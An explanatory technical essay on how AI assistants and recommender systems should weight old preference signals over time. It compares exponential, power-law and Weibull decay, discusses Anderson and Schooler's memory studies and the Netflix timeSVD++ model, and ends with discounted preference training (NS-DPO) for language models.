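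When no new signals arrive, the total weight falls, and a system can treat that total as its confidence in the estimate. According to the bayesianbandits guide, decay in that library widens the uncertainty around an estimate without moving it, which makes the program more likely to try alternatives. The effective sample size stays the same while no signals arrive, because it depends only on the signals' relative weights.

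The estimate does move if another part of the calculation doesn't fade. Many systems blend a user's signals with a default, such as the average for all users. Suppose Ruth's ratings average 8 and have a total weight of 20, while a default of 5 has a fixed weight of 5. The blended estimate is 7.4. After a month without ratings it is 6.4, so the assistant will suggest milder food even though Ruth has said nothing to suggest a change in taste. Ranking memories by age has a similar effect, because new memories on other subjects keep arriving while she is silent about this one.

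Confidence should fall somewhat during silence, because the preference may be drifting unobserved, but exponential decay reduces it far too quickly for a random walk. In the Kalman filter, each day without a rating adds *q* to the error variance, whereas decay divides the remaining weight by a constant factor. With one rating a day and q = 0.01, the two methods agree. After 30 days of silence, the Kalman filter would give Ruth's next rating 28% of the weight, and exponential decay would give it 66%. After 100 days, the Kalman filter would give it 52% and exponential decay more than 99.9%, so a single rating would replace nearly everything the assistant had learned about her taste in spice. Movellan notes that the two methods differ when observations arrive at irregular intervals, and that the Kalman filter has the advantage of providing an estimate of its uncertainty. The difference may be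 small in other data. Gardner describes one attempt to replace age-based weights with optimal ones for series with missing observations, which gave about the same results on the two series tested.

A designer also has to decide whether weights decay per day or per signal. With γ = 0.95 per signal, the half-life is six and a half hours for someone who gives 50 signals a day and about three months for someone who gives one a week. There is no reason to think the first person's tastes change 350 times as fast. With γ = 0.95 per day, the half-life is 13.5 days for both, but the effective sample size is about 1,950 for the frequent user and 6 for the occasional one. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts a gain *K* for signals Δt apart into a time constant of −Δt / ln(1 − K), the time in which a weight falls to 37% of its initial value. For daily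 signals, a gain of 0.095 gives a time constant of ten days.

The bayesianbandits guide recommends decaying on a schedule, such as once a night, because shoppers' preferences change over weeks or months rather than with each page load. This is sensible for changes that come with life events, but for habituation to chilli, counting meals is more accurate than counting days.

### The case for simple decay

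Exponential decay takes little computation or storage, because updating an average with a new signal requires only the previous average, its total weight and the time of the last signal. Gardner reports that the Navy adopted the method throughout its inventory systems in the 1950s because it saved data storage. Models such as Bradley–Terry are harder to update because an exact fit has to revisit old comparisons, but *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* offers approximations for such cases.

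The method has only one parameter, and a poor choice adds only limited error. If the preference is a random walk with q = 0.01, doubling the gain from its best value of 0.095 raises the typical error by about 14%, and halving it raises the error by about 13%. A designer with a rough idea of how fast a taste drifts can therefore get most of the benefit. More flexible models have to learn more from each user, but many users give only a few signals about any one matter.

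Simple smoothing also has a good record in forecasting. Gardner calls it the most robust forecasting method and cites studies in which it did well on many series that were not random walks with noise. In one simulation, letting software choose among several related models gave significantly larger errors than simple smoothing, because the software often chose the wrong one. That comparison favoured simple smoothing, since the simulated data came from the process for which it is optimal. Attempts to adjust the smoothing rate automatically provide better evidence. In 2005, after half a century of research, Gardner could point to only one such method that credibly improved accuracy over a fixed rate. Most of this evidence comes from sales and economic series, in which observations arrive at regular intervals and seldom depend on a single person's change of mind.

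When a preference may change and the user signals it often, slow decay is a better starting point than no decay. The bayesianbandits guide instead advises starting without decay if a developer does not know whether preferences change at all, because unnecessary decay discards information. After 1,000 signals about a steady preference, a discounted average with γ = 0.99 has a typical error a little over twice that of a plain average. But if the preference reverses after those 1,000 signals, the discounted average needs only 69 more signals for the new evidence to outweigh the old, while the plain average needs about 1,000.

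## Why one decay rate fails for a whole person

The random walk behind exponential decay describes one preference that drifts at one speed. Ruth has many preferences, and some of them last for years while others end within weeks. Suppose that today is 1 December, that her illness ended three weeks ago, and that she last ordered beef 35 days ago, just before she became vegetarian. An assistant that applies one half-life to everything she has said will give her signals these weights:

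| Signal | Age (days) | Weight at a 30-day half-life | Weight at a 365-day half-life | Still a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest request for short replies | 5 | 0.89 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Last day of the bland diet | 21 | 0.62 | 0.96 | No |
| Last beef order | 35 | 0.45 | 0.94 | No |
| Last December's gift requests | 365 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Peanut allergy | 400 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | Yes |

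With a half-life of 30 days, the allergy and the gift requests have almost no weight left. With a half-life of 365 days, they keep about half their weight, but the assistant treats plain rice and soup as an almost current wish. No intermediate half-life solves both problems, because cutting the diet's weight to 0.1 within three weeks requires a half-life of about six days, while keeping the allergy's weight at 0.9 after 400 days requires one of about seven years. The request for short replies retains its weight at either setting only because Ruth keeps repeating it.

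The allergy's low weight causes harm when the assistant ranks memories or deletes the weakest ones. If the assistant were estimating whether Ruth can eat peanuts, her one statement would determine the answer at any weight, because there is no other evidence to weigh against it.

A single decay rate works better when preferences differ less. In the Kalman filter, the best gain for a slowly drifting taste is close to the square root of *q*, so a hundredfold difference in drift variance requires only a tenfold difference in gain. The Santa Fe Institute describes a similar result from a model by Eddie Lee, David Krakauer and Jessica Flack, in which an organism's best learning rate scales with the square root of the rate at which its environment changes. If one of Ruth's tastes has a *q* of 0.01 and another has 0.0001, swapping their best gains would more than double each taste's typical error,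 but using an intermediate gain of about 0.03 for both would raise each error by only a third. One rate is a tolerable compromise for these two tastes, but the allergy and the diet need half-lives that differ by a factor of about 400.

### Mixed lifespans and power-law decay

When signals have different lifespans, a single exponential decay curve makes mistakes about individual signals. It is also wrong on average, except at the one signal age where the designer fits it.

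Suppose half of a user's preferences last 10 days on average and the other half 1,000 days, and that within each group a preference is equally likely to end on any day. The share still in force after *t* days is:

S(t) = ½e^(−t/10) + ½e^(−t/1000)

This gives 68% after 10 days and 47% after 60. An exponential curve that passes through 68% at day 10 falls to 10% at day 60. If the curve is fitted at day 60 instead, it predicts 88% at day 10, when the true figure is 68%, and 1% after a year, when the true figure is 35%.

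The hazard rate explains the mismatch. It is the chance that a preference still in force ends in the next unit of time, and under exponential decay it is constant. In this example it is about 10% a day for the short-lived group and 0.1% for the long-lived one. For the two groups together, it starts at about 5% but falls to 2.8% by day 10 and 0.13% by day 60, when 99.7% of the surviving preferences are long-lived. The combined rate falls because the short-lived preferences end sooner, not because any preference becomes more durable with age.

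Real lifespans will not fall into two neat groups, but the same argument works for a continuous spread. Let each preference have its own constant hazard rate μ, and let these rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers. It has a shape *a* and a scale *b*, and its mean is *ab*. The share of preferences in force at age *t* is the average of e^(−μt) over all the rates:

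S(t) = ∫ e^(−μt) × μ^(a−1) e^(−μ/b) / (b^a Γ(a)) dμ

The two exponentials combine into e^(−μ(t + 1/b)). The integral of μ^(a−1) times that term is Γ(a) / (t + 1/b)^a, so the constant Γ(a) cancels and leaves:

S(t) = (1 + bt)^(−a)

hazard rate at age t = ab / (1 + bt)

This is a power-law curve whose hazard rate starts at the average of all the rates and falls with age. *Spurious Power Laws of Learning and Forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2009) uses the same derivation to explain why averages over many learners or remembered items tend to follow power curves.

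With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 per day, the hazard rate begins at 5% a day, as in the example with two groups. About 71% of preferences survive 10 days, 38% survive 60 and 16% survive a year. An exponential curve with the same starting rate would leave 61% after 10 days, 5% after 60 and about one in 84 million after a year. The two curves are close for about the first week, so a designer who tunes a decay rate on short histories may not notice that it fails over longer periods.

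A falling hazard rate also means that a long-held preference, once confirmed, is more likely to last than a new one. With these values, a preference that Ruth has just stated for the first time has a 50% chance of lasting another 30 days. If she confirms a preference that she first stated a year ago, that chance is 96%. Under exponential decay the two chances would be equal, so an assistant would lose no information by resetting a memory's age to zero whenever she confirmed it. When lifespans vary, resetting the age discards the evidence that the preference has already lasted a year.

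The formula also applies to a single preference if the assistant does not know which kind it is. When Ruth first asked for plain rice, she might have been ill for a week or changing her diet for good. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, made the corresponding point about future rewards that may never arrive. A known, constant hazard rate justifies exponential discounting, but people in experiments discount as if the hazard rate fell with delay. Sozou showed that uncertainty about the hazard rate could explain this.

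The exact power curve depends on the gamma distribution, but other distributions can produce a similar shape. According to *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, which extends the 2009 analysis, an average of exponentials stays exponential only if all the rates are identical. Rates drawn from a uniform distribution starting at zero, or from a half-normal distribution, also give averages that approach a power curve over time. In simulations, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential did when more than a few curves were averaged. However, if every preference had at least some minimum hazard rate, the average would eventually fall at least as fast as an exponential with that rate.

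These results also mean that a power curve may fit pooled data from thousands of users well without describing how any one preference ages. The average preference has a 16% chance of lasting a year, but we can't infer that Ruth's allergy has the same chance.

Weibull curves are a flexible alternative. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, recommend one for assistants' memories:

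w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here η sets the timescale and κ the shape. The curve is an ordinary exponential if κ is 1, and the hazard rate falls with age if κ is below 1. In the example with two groups, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 and η = 130 days passes through both 68% at day 10 and 47% at day 60. It predicts 23% after a year, which is below the true 35% but much closer to it than 1%.

If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with age, which neither an exponential nor the power curve can represent. A rising hazard suits a temporary exception such as Ruth's diet, which was unlikely to end on its second day and very likely to end within six weeks. With κ = 3 and η = 20 days, the weight is 0.96 after one week, 0.31 after three and about 0.0001 after six. The assistant would have to know that Ruth was ill to choose this curve, because applying it to a lasting preference would discard that preference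 just as abruptly.

### When people need old information again

Designers of assistants often borrow their decay curves from research on human forgetting. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives the example of MemoryBank, a memory system that applies psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curves with one rate for every kind of fact. In the 1880s, Ebbinghaus measured how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days.

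Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, found that a power function fitted Ebbinghaus's results closely and an exponential did not. Their fitted curve puts the saving in relearning at 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. An exponential through the first two of these points would leave almost nothing after 31 days. Other data make the exact curve less certain. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 functions to each of 210 published data sets. The four best-fitting functions were hard to tell apart. They included the power function and an exponential in the square root of time, which is a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5.

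Anderson and Schooler proposed that people forget in this way because memory keeps available what a person is most likely to need. They tested the idea by measuring how often information came up again in two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of what adults said to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's incoming email. For each word in the headlines, they took a 100-day period and measured how the chance of the word appearing on day 101 depended on the time since it last appeared. They did the same for words over 100 utterances to a child, and for people who had sent Anderson email.

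In all three sources, the odds of a return fell as a power function of the gap since the last appearance, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. Exponential functions did not fit any of them. For headlines, the fitted curve gives a word about a 12% chance of appearing if it last appeared one day earlier, 2.6% after ten days and 0.5% after a hundred. Each doubling of the gap cuts the odds by about 40%, whether from two days to four or from 40 to 80.

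The timing of earlier uses also mattered. Among words that had appeared exactly twice in the 100 days, the exponent was 0.49 if the two appearances were close together and 0.20 if they were at least ten days apart. In the email data, the exponents were 1.03 and 0.48. Anderson and Schooler attribute this to some items coming up steadily while others have a brief burst of use. Ruth's requests for rice and soup look like such a burst, and her requests for short replies look like steady use. An assistant that recorded when she made each request could tell them apart even if the latest request of each kind were equally old.

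*The environmental basis of memory* (2023) studied the question using much larger datasets of tweets from popular sources and comments on popular Reddit forums. None of the existing mathematical models of memory it compared did well at predicting when a word would return. A new model did better, and one of its critical variables was range, the span of time over which an item occurs. Ruth's bland diet has a range of three weeks. If she has asked for gift ideas two Decembers in a row, that interest has a range of a year. But she has mentioned her allergy only once, so its range is zero, and by this measure it looks like the most fleeting of the three.

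### Whether a memory is needed and whether it is true

These studies measure the chance that someone will need a piece of information, which is different from the chance that it is still true. For example, few people look up an earthquake a year later, although it is still true that it happened. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* tracked page views after earthquakes, air accidents, deaths of well-known people and other events. Views fell exponentially at first, then more slowly as a power function, typically switching 10 or 11 days after the peak.

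For a preference signal, need is the chance that its subject will come up, and validity is the chance that the preference still applies. Ruth's allergy has low need on most days but high validity. Her former liking for beef stew has high need because it bears on nearly every dinner request, but it is no longer valid. A single recency weight has to represent both quantities, so it ranks the stew above the allergy.

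An assistant usually has better evidence than a memory's age for whether it needs that memory. Once Ruth has asked for a dessert recipe, the assistant clearly needs to know about her peanut allergy, however long ago she last mentioned it. Age is more useful before a request arrives, when a system has to predict which memories it will need, for example to decide which ones to keep in fast storage. The formula Lam and colleagues recommend counts time from a memory's last successful retrieval, so it too mostly measures use.

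A system that ranks memories by how likely they are to be needed should also account for the stakes. Anderson and Schooler describe a memory search that continues as long as *pG* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the chance of needing the next memory, *G* is the gain from retrieving it and *C* is the cost of considering it. If considering a memory costs a hundredth of a cent and avoiding an allergic reaction is worth $10,000, the assistant should check its memory of the allergy whenever the chance of needing it is above one in 100 million. *G* can be negative for an outdated memory, because using it can make the answer worse.

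Human memory is therefore a doubtful model for tracking whether information is still valid. Anderson, Tweney and colleagues (1997), in *Need probability affects retention*, had 20 people memorise three numbers at a time and then read other numbers aloud for between 1 and 16 seconds. Only some rounds ended with a recall test. In half of the design, the chance of a test rose with the delay from 29% to 100%, and in the other half it fell from 100% to 29%. People forgot faster when long delays seldom led to a test. Their forgetting adapted to how often they would need the numbers, but the experiment did not address whether the numbers were still correct.

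Judging whether a preference still holds requires different evidence, such as how long such preferences usually last, whether the user has confirmed it, and whether a later statement has replaced it. The curves for headlines and email can't provide this evidence. They also cover only 100 days, which is too short to reveal an interest that returns every December.

### Two histories that no decay curve can tell apart

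A better curve than the exponential would give the allergy more weight, but not enough. Under the power curve with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the allergy's weight after 400 days is 0.16 instead of 0.0001, but the bland diet's weight is 0.57. Any curve that falls with age will give the diet more weight than the allergy, because the diet is more recent. A curve could rise again at 365 days to bring back the gift requests, but it would also bring back every taste Ruth had a year ago and has since given up.

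Mullick and Tüzün prove a more general result. Their first theorem covers any rule that scores a memory using only its age and its similarity to the request. The rule can combine these two numbers in any way, so the theorem applies to exponential, power-law and Weibull curves, sliding windows, and formulas learned by a neural network. For every such rule, there are two histories whose memories it must rank the same way, even though the correct rankings differ.

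Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to order her a coffee. She said 30 days ago that she takes oat milk in her coffee. The assistant should order soy milk if she said yesterday that she had switched to soy, but oat milk if she said yesterday that her sister takes soy.

Now suppose that, in both histories, the older remark has a similarity of 0.96 to the request and the newer one 0.94, the values Mullick and Tüzün use in their proof. The scoring rule receives the same inputs both times, (0.96, 30 days) and (0.94, 1 day), so it ranks the remarks the same way and gets at least one of the two orders wrong. If the two histories are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

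If the assistant scores remarks by a weighted sum of recency and similarity, changing the weights cannot make it right in both histories. With a 30-day half-life, the older remark has a recency of 0.50 and the newer one 0.98. If recency has a weight of 0.3 and similarity 0.7, the remarks score 0.82 and 0.95, and Ruth gets soy milk in both histories. If the designer lowers the weight on recency below about 0.04, she gets oat milk in both.

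Neither age nor similarity shows whether the newer remark supersedes the older one, meaning that it is about the same matter and replaces it. Similarity helps little even in more ordinary cases. In 73 pairs of a current and a superseded fact from Mullick and Tüzün's simulated conversations, the median difference in similarity was 0.06.

They use the same method to show that other kinds of information are necessary. Suppose Ruth mentioned two dentist's appointments yesterday, one this Thursday and one last month. Both memories are a day old, but only the first should prompt a reminder. That reminder should also become more prominent as the appointment approaches, but a weight that falls with the memory's age can only make it less prominent. The questions "What do I eat?" and "What did I use to eat?" may be about equally similar to all of Ruth's remarks on food, but they require opposite rankings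 of her old and new diets.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof relies on the fact that a rule gives the same output whenever it has the same inputs. Changing the shape of the decay curve therefore cannot solve the problem, because the inputs lack the information needed to tell the two histories apart. The proof does not show how often the problem occurs. The error rate of one half assumes that the two histories are equally common. If nine in ten such pairs were replacements, an assistant that always favoured the newer remark would be wrong only one time in ten. Favouring the latest statement may work well for matters that people rarely mention except to announce a change, such as a home address.

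The theorem also covers only ranking, and an assistant does more than rank memories. If it retrieves both remarks about milk and passes them to a language model, the model can read that Ruth has switched, or that the soy drinker is her sister, and order correctly in both histories. This can't happen if the system deletes the lower-ranked memory or retrieves other memories in its place. It may be unreliable even when the model is given all the facts it needs. Mullick and Tüzün gave the language model GPT-5.4 ten retrieved facts for each question. With facts from the popular memory system Mem0, letting the model reason before it answered reduced the rate of unsupported answers by 4.5 percentage points, but the rate was still 18.2 points higher than with facts from a system that tracks replacements. The users were simulated, another language model judged the answers, and Mem0 ran with its default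 settings, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real conversations.

Even when similarity and age are enough to rank the memories correctly in each case, one weighting of the two may not suit every case. When Ruth asked for a dessert recipe, her allergy had a similarity of 0.8 and a recency near 0, while her remark about a lemon tart had 0.6 and 0.9. The allergy comes first only if the weight on recency is at most 0.18. Suppose she then asks for a dinner recipe. An old remark that she loves beef stew has a similarity of 0.85 and a recency of 0.25, while her newer statement that she is now vegetarian has 0.70 and 0.50. The newer statement comes first only if the weight on recency is at least 0.375, so no single weight works for both requests.

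Mullick and Tüzün looked for such conflicts in their own data. They paired each of 54 cases in which an old fact about a number should outrank a newer distraction with each of 29 in which a current fact should outrank an expired plan. In 99.8% of the 1,566 pairs, no single weight worked for both cases. In another version of their system, the figure was 70.9%. These rates probably overstate the difficulty for other designs, because the researchers chose cases that conflict and used half-lives of 4 to 19 days on conversations that covered 18 months. Most old memories therefore had recency scores near zero, so changing the weight did little to separate them.

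The theorem no longer applies once a system records more than similarity and age, and the extra records can be simple. Mullick and Tüzün compared their full system, which sorts facts into 11 categories with different decay rates, with a version that had no categories and no decay. The simpler version ranked memories by similarity alone but marked facts that had expired, that later facts had replaced or that the user had withdrawn. The two versions' shares of correct answers did not differ significantly (a difference of 1.7 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −6.0 to +2.7). But the full system gave unsupported answers 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the simpler version, mostly because it declined to answer more questions.

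Such marks help only if they are correct. On BEAM, a benchmark built by other researchers, Mullick and Tüzün's system correctly answered 33 of 70 questions about updated facts, and 43 when they switched off its rules for replacement, expiry and decay. In 10 of the 12 cases where the two versions disagreed, the full system had treated separate facts as if they were about the same thing and retired the one that held the current value. With Ruth, the same kind of mistake would be to read the remark about her sister's coffee as a change in Ruth's own.

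## Two tests of discounting: film ratings and language-model training

Two studies used exponential decay to discount old signals in very different data, and reached opposite results. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, found that predictions of film ratings were most accurate with no decay. In 2025, Son and colleagues found that decay improved a language model's accuracy on current preferences by up to 20 percentage points.

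### Film ratings on Netflix

Netflix had released more than 100 million dated ratings for a public competition. Between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005, about half a million subscribers had rated 17,770 films from one to five stars. The task was to predict more than 1.4 million withheld ratings, which came later than the ratings the model had seen from the same subscribers. The competition scored predictions by root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical miss in stars.

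Koren first tried multiplying each rating's contribution to the fit by an exponentially decaying weight. Across two kinds of model and a range of decay rates, predictions improved as the decay weakened and were best with no decay. The paper gives no error figures for these trials, so it is unknown how much the decay worsened predictions.

Subscribers' tastes did change over the six years, but Koren argues that many old preferences persisted and that old ratings also contain information about the films. If thousands of people who loved one submarine film in 2001 also loved another, that link is still useful in 2005, even if those people prefer comedies by then. Subscribers gave about 200 ratings on average, so a model that discounted the older ones had little left to learn from.

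### How timeSVD++ represents change

Koren's alternative, timeSVD++, keeps every rating at full weight and adds terms for change. It extends a model called SVD++, which describes each film and each subscriber by a list of up to 200 numbers learned from the ratings. One number might turn out to measure how comic or dramatic a film is, and the matching number for a subscriber how much they like comedy. The predicted rating is:

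rating = μ + b_film + b_user + q · (p + y)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_film is how far the film's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, and b_user is the same for the subscriber's ratings. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 stars less than the average person. The estimate before considering Joe's tastes is therefore 3.9 stars. The last term measures how well the film's list, *q*, matches the subscriber's list, *p*. The adjustment *y* depends on which films the subscriber chose to rate, regardless of how many stars they gave.

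In timeSVD++, b_film, b_user and *p* depend on the date, but *q* does not, because films do not change. Each film has a separate adjustment for each of 30 periods of about ten weeks. For a subscriber on day *t*:

b_user(t) = b + α × dev(t) + b_day

The stable part is *b*. The next term is slow drift, at a rate α that the model learns for each subscriber. The quantity dev(t) is the number of days between *t* and the average date of the subscriber's ratings, raised to the power 0.4, and is negative for earlier dates. The power makes drift grow more slowly farther from the average date, so a date 400 days away has only 1.7 times as much drift as one 100 days away. The last term, b_day, is a separate adjustment for each day on which the subscriber rated films.

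Every number in *p* has the same three parts. The model can therefore represent both a subscriber's shift from psychological thrillers to crime dramas over a year and a single untypical evening. Koren included single-day effects because a person's ratings on a given day tended to cluster around one value. This might be due to the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account.

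To compare these kinds of change, Koren added them one at a time to a simpler model without the taste lists *q* and *p*:

| Terms in the model | Error (stars) |
|---|---|
| Fixed averages for films and subscribers | 0.9799 |
| Plus changes in each film's popularity | 0.9771 |
| Plus slow drift in each subscriber's average | 0.9731 |
| Plus single-day effects | 0.9605 |
| Plus changes in how widely each subscriber spreads their ratings | 0.9555 |

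Modelling single-day effects reduced the error about three times as much as modelling slow drift did. Exponential decay handles such effects badly because it gives the most weight to the latest day, whatever the subscriber's mood. In timeSVD++, b_day accounts for much of the mood's effect, which allows a cleaner estimate of the stable part of the subscriber's ratings. For a future day with no ratings, b_day is zero. Koren did not try to forecast further changes in taste, which seemed too difficult with so few ratings per person, so the gain came from modelling past ratings more accurately.

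With the taste lists included and 200 numbers per list, timeSVD++ had an error of 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for the static SVD++. The 1.3% difference is larger than it looks because errors in this competition fell within a narrow range; Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514. With only 20 numbers per list, timeSVD++ had an error of 0.8891, still lower than that of SVD++ with 200.

Gains on other film ratings have been smaller. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) reports results for MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million ratings from a film recommendation site. Adding time to one model cut its error by 0.6%, from 0.7633 to 0.7587, and adding it to a stronger model cut the error by 0.5%, from 0.7563 to 0.7523.

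Some changes in the Netflix ratings were not changes in taste. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Using timeSVD++, Koren attributed the increase partly to a steady improvement in how well films suited the people who rated them and partly to a single shift in how people used the stars. Netflix might, for example, have changed the label for five stars from "superb movie" to "loved it". A system that discounted everything from before 2004 would adapt to the new scale but lose what the old ratings showed about people's tastes.

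Koren also looked for seasonal and weekly patterns and found none that improved predictions. The Netflix data are therefore a poor test of methods for recurring preferences such as Ruth's interest in gifts.

### Where decay helped recommender systems

Koren did find a use for exponential decay in another model, which predicts a subscriber's rating of one film from their ratings of other films. The model learns a weight for each pair of films. In the version with decay, it multiplies the influence of each earlier rating by:

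e^(−β × days between the two ratings)

The model learns a separate β for each subscriber. The new version reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885, although part of the improvement may have come from the time-varying averages it also included. Replacing the exponential with a power law gave slightly worse results.

This decay reduces how much an old rating affects a prediction for today, while the model still learns equally from ratings of every age. In the trials where decay did harm, it reduced how much the model learned from an old rating. Suppose someone loved two war films in the same week of 2001. That is good evidence that the films appeal to the same people, and it is just as good in 2005. If the person loved one film in 2001 and the other in 2005, the evidence is weaker, because their taste may have changed in between.

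Later studies also found benefits from applying decay to predictions. *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (Wu, Yeung and colleagues, 2010) used 1.8 million web bookmarks that 14,025 people had saved on the site Delicious. Its system measured the similarity of any two pages from everyone's full history, without decay. It then recommended pages similar to those a person had saved, giving less weight to older bookmarks. The researchers tested whether the system's top ten recommendations included the last page each person saved. This happened for about 1.0% of people without decay, 1.5% with exponential decay, and 1.7% with a curve based on how the usefulness of bookmarks changed with age. The researchers tuned each curve on the same results they reported, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

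The best exponential curve had a half-life of just under ten hours, and few people's tastes change that quickly. Wu and colleagues found that a bookmark's usefulness fell for the first three hours or so, stayed about the same until day ten, and then fell slowly. They attribute the early fall to people shifting attention between subjects. Their best curve gives a bookmark from an hour ago about five times the weight of one from last week, but one from 100 days ago still has half the weight of last week's. Much of the benefit of fast decay therefore came from following what a person was doing that day, which is closer to need than to a change of preference.

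Decay rates can also differ between people. Ghiye, Barreau and colleagues (2023) tested this at the bank BNP Paribas in *Adaptive Collaborative Filtering with Personalized Time Decay Functions for Financial Product Recommendation*. They used 492,702 price requests from 2,118 institutional clients for 2,246 government bonds. The model summarised each client by up to 20 of their most recent requests from the past 100 days, and a neural network learned a decay rate for each pairing of client and bond. In the fixed versions, every rate was 1. The table gives mean average precision for short and long histories. This measures how near the top of the list the system placed the right bonds and clients.

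| Weighting of past requests | Last 5 requests | Last 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.5% | 20.4% |
| Exponential, fixed rate | 13.8% | 21.5% |
| Exponential, learned rates | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Power law, fixed rate | 18.5% | 23.5% |
| Power law, learned rates | 19.0% | 23.6% |

With histories of 5, 10 or 15 requests, the fixed exponential did worse than equal weights, probably because its rate was far too high. If the curve had the usual form, e^(−days), its half-life was about 17 hours. Learning the rates corrected this but improved the power law by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Ghiye and colleagues suggest that interest may fade at a similar rate for all clients and bonds. Alternatively, the rates may differ and the power law may already approximate their mixture, as it does for preferences with mixed lifespans. The test covered one month, and the 100-day limit excluded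 any interest that returned after a longer gap.

Evidence on discounting in training is more mixed. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (Ouyang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studied models at LinkedIn that learn from each new batch of data while a penalty keeps them close to the previous model. The penalty is multiplied by a forgetting factor. The best value was around 1, and a value of 1 leaves the old data at full strength. Compared with full retraining on 75 days of data, models predicting job applications were 4.4% less accurate without the penalty and only 0.1% less accurate with it.

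On advertising data from the company Criteo, full retraining on 16 days of clicks did worse than updating the previous model on only the newest day's clicks. Adding the penalty helped a little more. Old clicks in this data may go out of date because the advertisements change, even if the people do not. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) similarly suggests that training on recent data often works well because conditions on the service's side change over time. Such changes could also help explain why, in *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* (2022), users with recent activity got better recommendations and a long history could make recommendations worse.

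*Sliding Window Training* (2024) agrees with the Netflix result. It compared a recommender trained only on each user's recent events with versions also trained on windows reaching further back, to as many as 1,000 events. Using the older events improved every measure, including how well the model represented the items. This fits Koren's argument that old behaviour is informative about items even when the user has changed.

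Some designers have changed the shape of decay to keep more of this information. Sánchez-Moreno, Zheng and Moreno-García (2020), in *Time-Aware Music Recommender Systems*, describe a weight of 0.5 + 0.5e^(−λt), which never falls below half. For repeat shopping, *Modeling Personalized Item Frequency Information for Next-basket Recommendation* (2020) uses one decay rate within groups of neighbouring purchases and another between groups, because a single rate was too inflexible. But both schemes give newer signals more weight than older ones. *Time-Aware Item Weighting for the Next Basket Recommendations* (2023) argues that this and using the same weights for every product could limit accuracy. For example, someone who bought washing powder yesterday is less likely to need it today than someone who bought it a month ago.

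### Discounted training for language models

Son and colleagues applied decay to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. They let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model vary over time, so the chance that people prefer A to B at time *t* depends on s_A(t) − s_B(t).

DPO derives an answer's score from the language model itself:

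s = τ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

The constant τ controls how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. An answer's score rises when training makes the answer more likely, and training continues until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The discounted method, NS-DPO, minimises:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(preferred answer over rejected answer)

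Here *T* is the present and *t* is the time of the comparison, so comparisons from the latest time step have a weight of 1. The probabilities come from the scores at time *T*. Although the researchers assume that scores change, NS-DPO fits only the current ones and treats older comparisons as less reliable evidence about them. Unlike timeSVD++, it has no terms for what a person wanted in the past.

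### The variation budget

To choose γ, Son and colleagues use a variation budget, an upper limit on how much preferences change in total. Let θ_t be the list of *d* numbers that defines the preferences at time *t*. The budget *B* satisfies:

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

Each term is the distance that the preferences move in one time step. The recommended discount factor is:

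γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

In the synthetic experiment, *d* is 8, *T* is 101, and the preferences move a total distance of about 3.14. The formula gives γ = 0.94, a half-life of about 11 time steps. If a designer overestimated that distance fourfold, 1 − γ would double and the half-life would fall to about five steps.

The theory assumes that the designer knows the budget *B*, but a film service or an assistant would have to estimate it from the same signals it is weighting. Even a correct budget does not show when preferences changed. A sudden reversal yesterday and the same reversal a year ago have the same budget and so the same γ, although after yesterday's reversal nearly all the data are out of date. The next section covers methods that estimate when a change happened.

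With this γ, the researchers prove a limit on regret, the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best possible policy for the current preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret after *n* comparisons is at most:

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods for preferences that do not change have a limit proportional to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many. The proof separates error due to limited, noisy data from error due to drift, which is another form of the trade-off between precision and lag.

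The proof covers a simplified class of models, in which a fixed set of features and a list of adjustable numbers determine the probability of each answer. It also requires a minimum number of comparisons at every time step. A company that collects ratings from thousands of people each day could meet that condition, but a single user often could not.

### Four experiments with simulated change

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on one artificial problem and three language-model datasets. They measured accuracy as the share of unseen pairs of answers in which the trained model scored the currently preferred answer higher, so guessing would get 50%. Accuracy shows how well the model ranks answers but doesn't test the answers it writes.

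The artificial problem had 100 time steps with 20 comparisons each. Preferences stayed fixed for the first 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO exceeded 80% accuracy for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and behaved more like ordinary DPO as γ approached 1. A sliding window of 33 steps reached similar accuracy, but needed more training and was more sensitive to the window's length.

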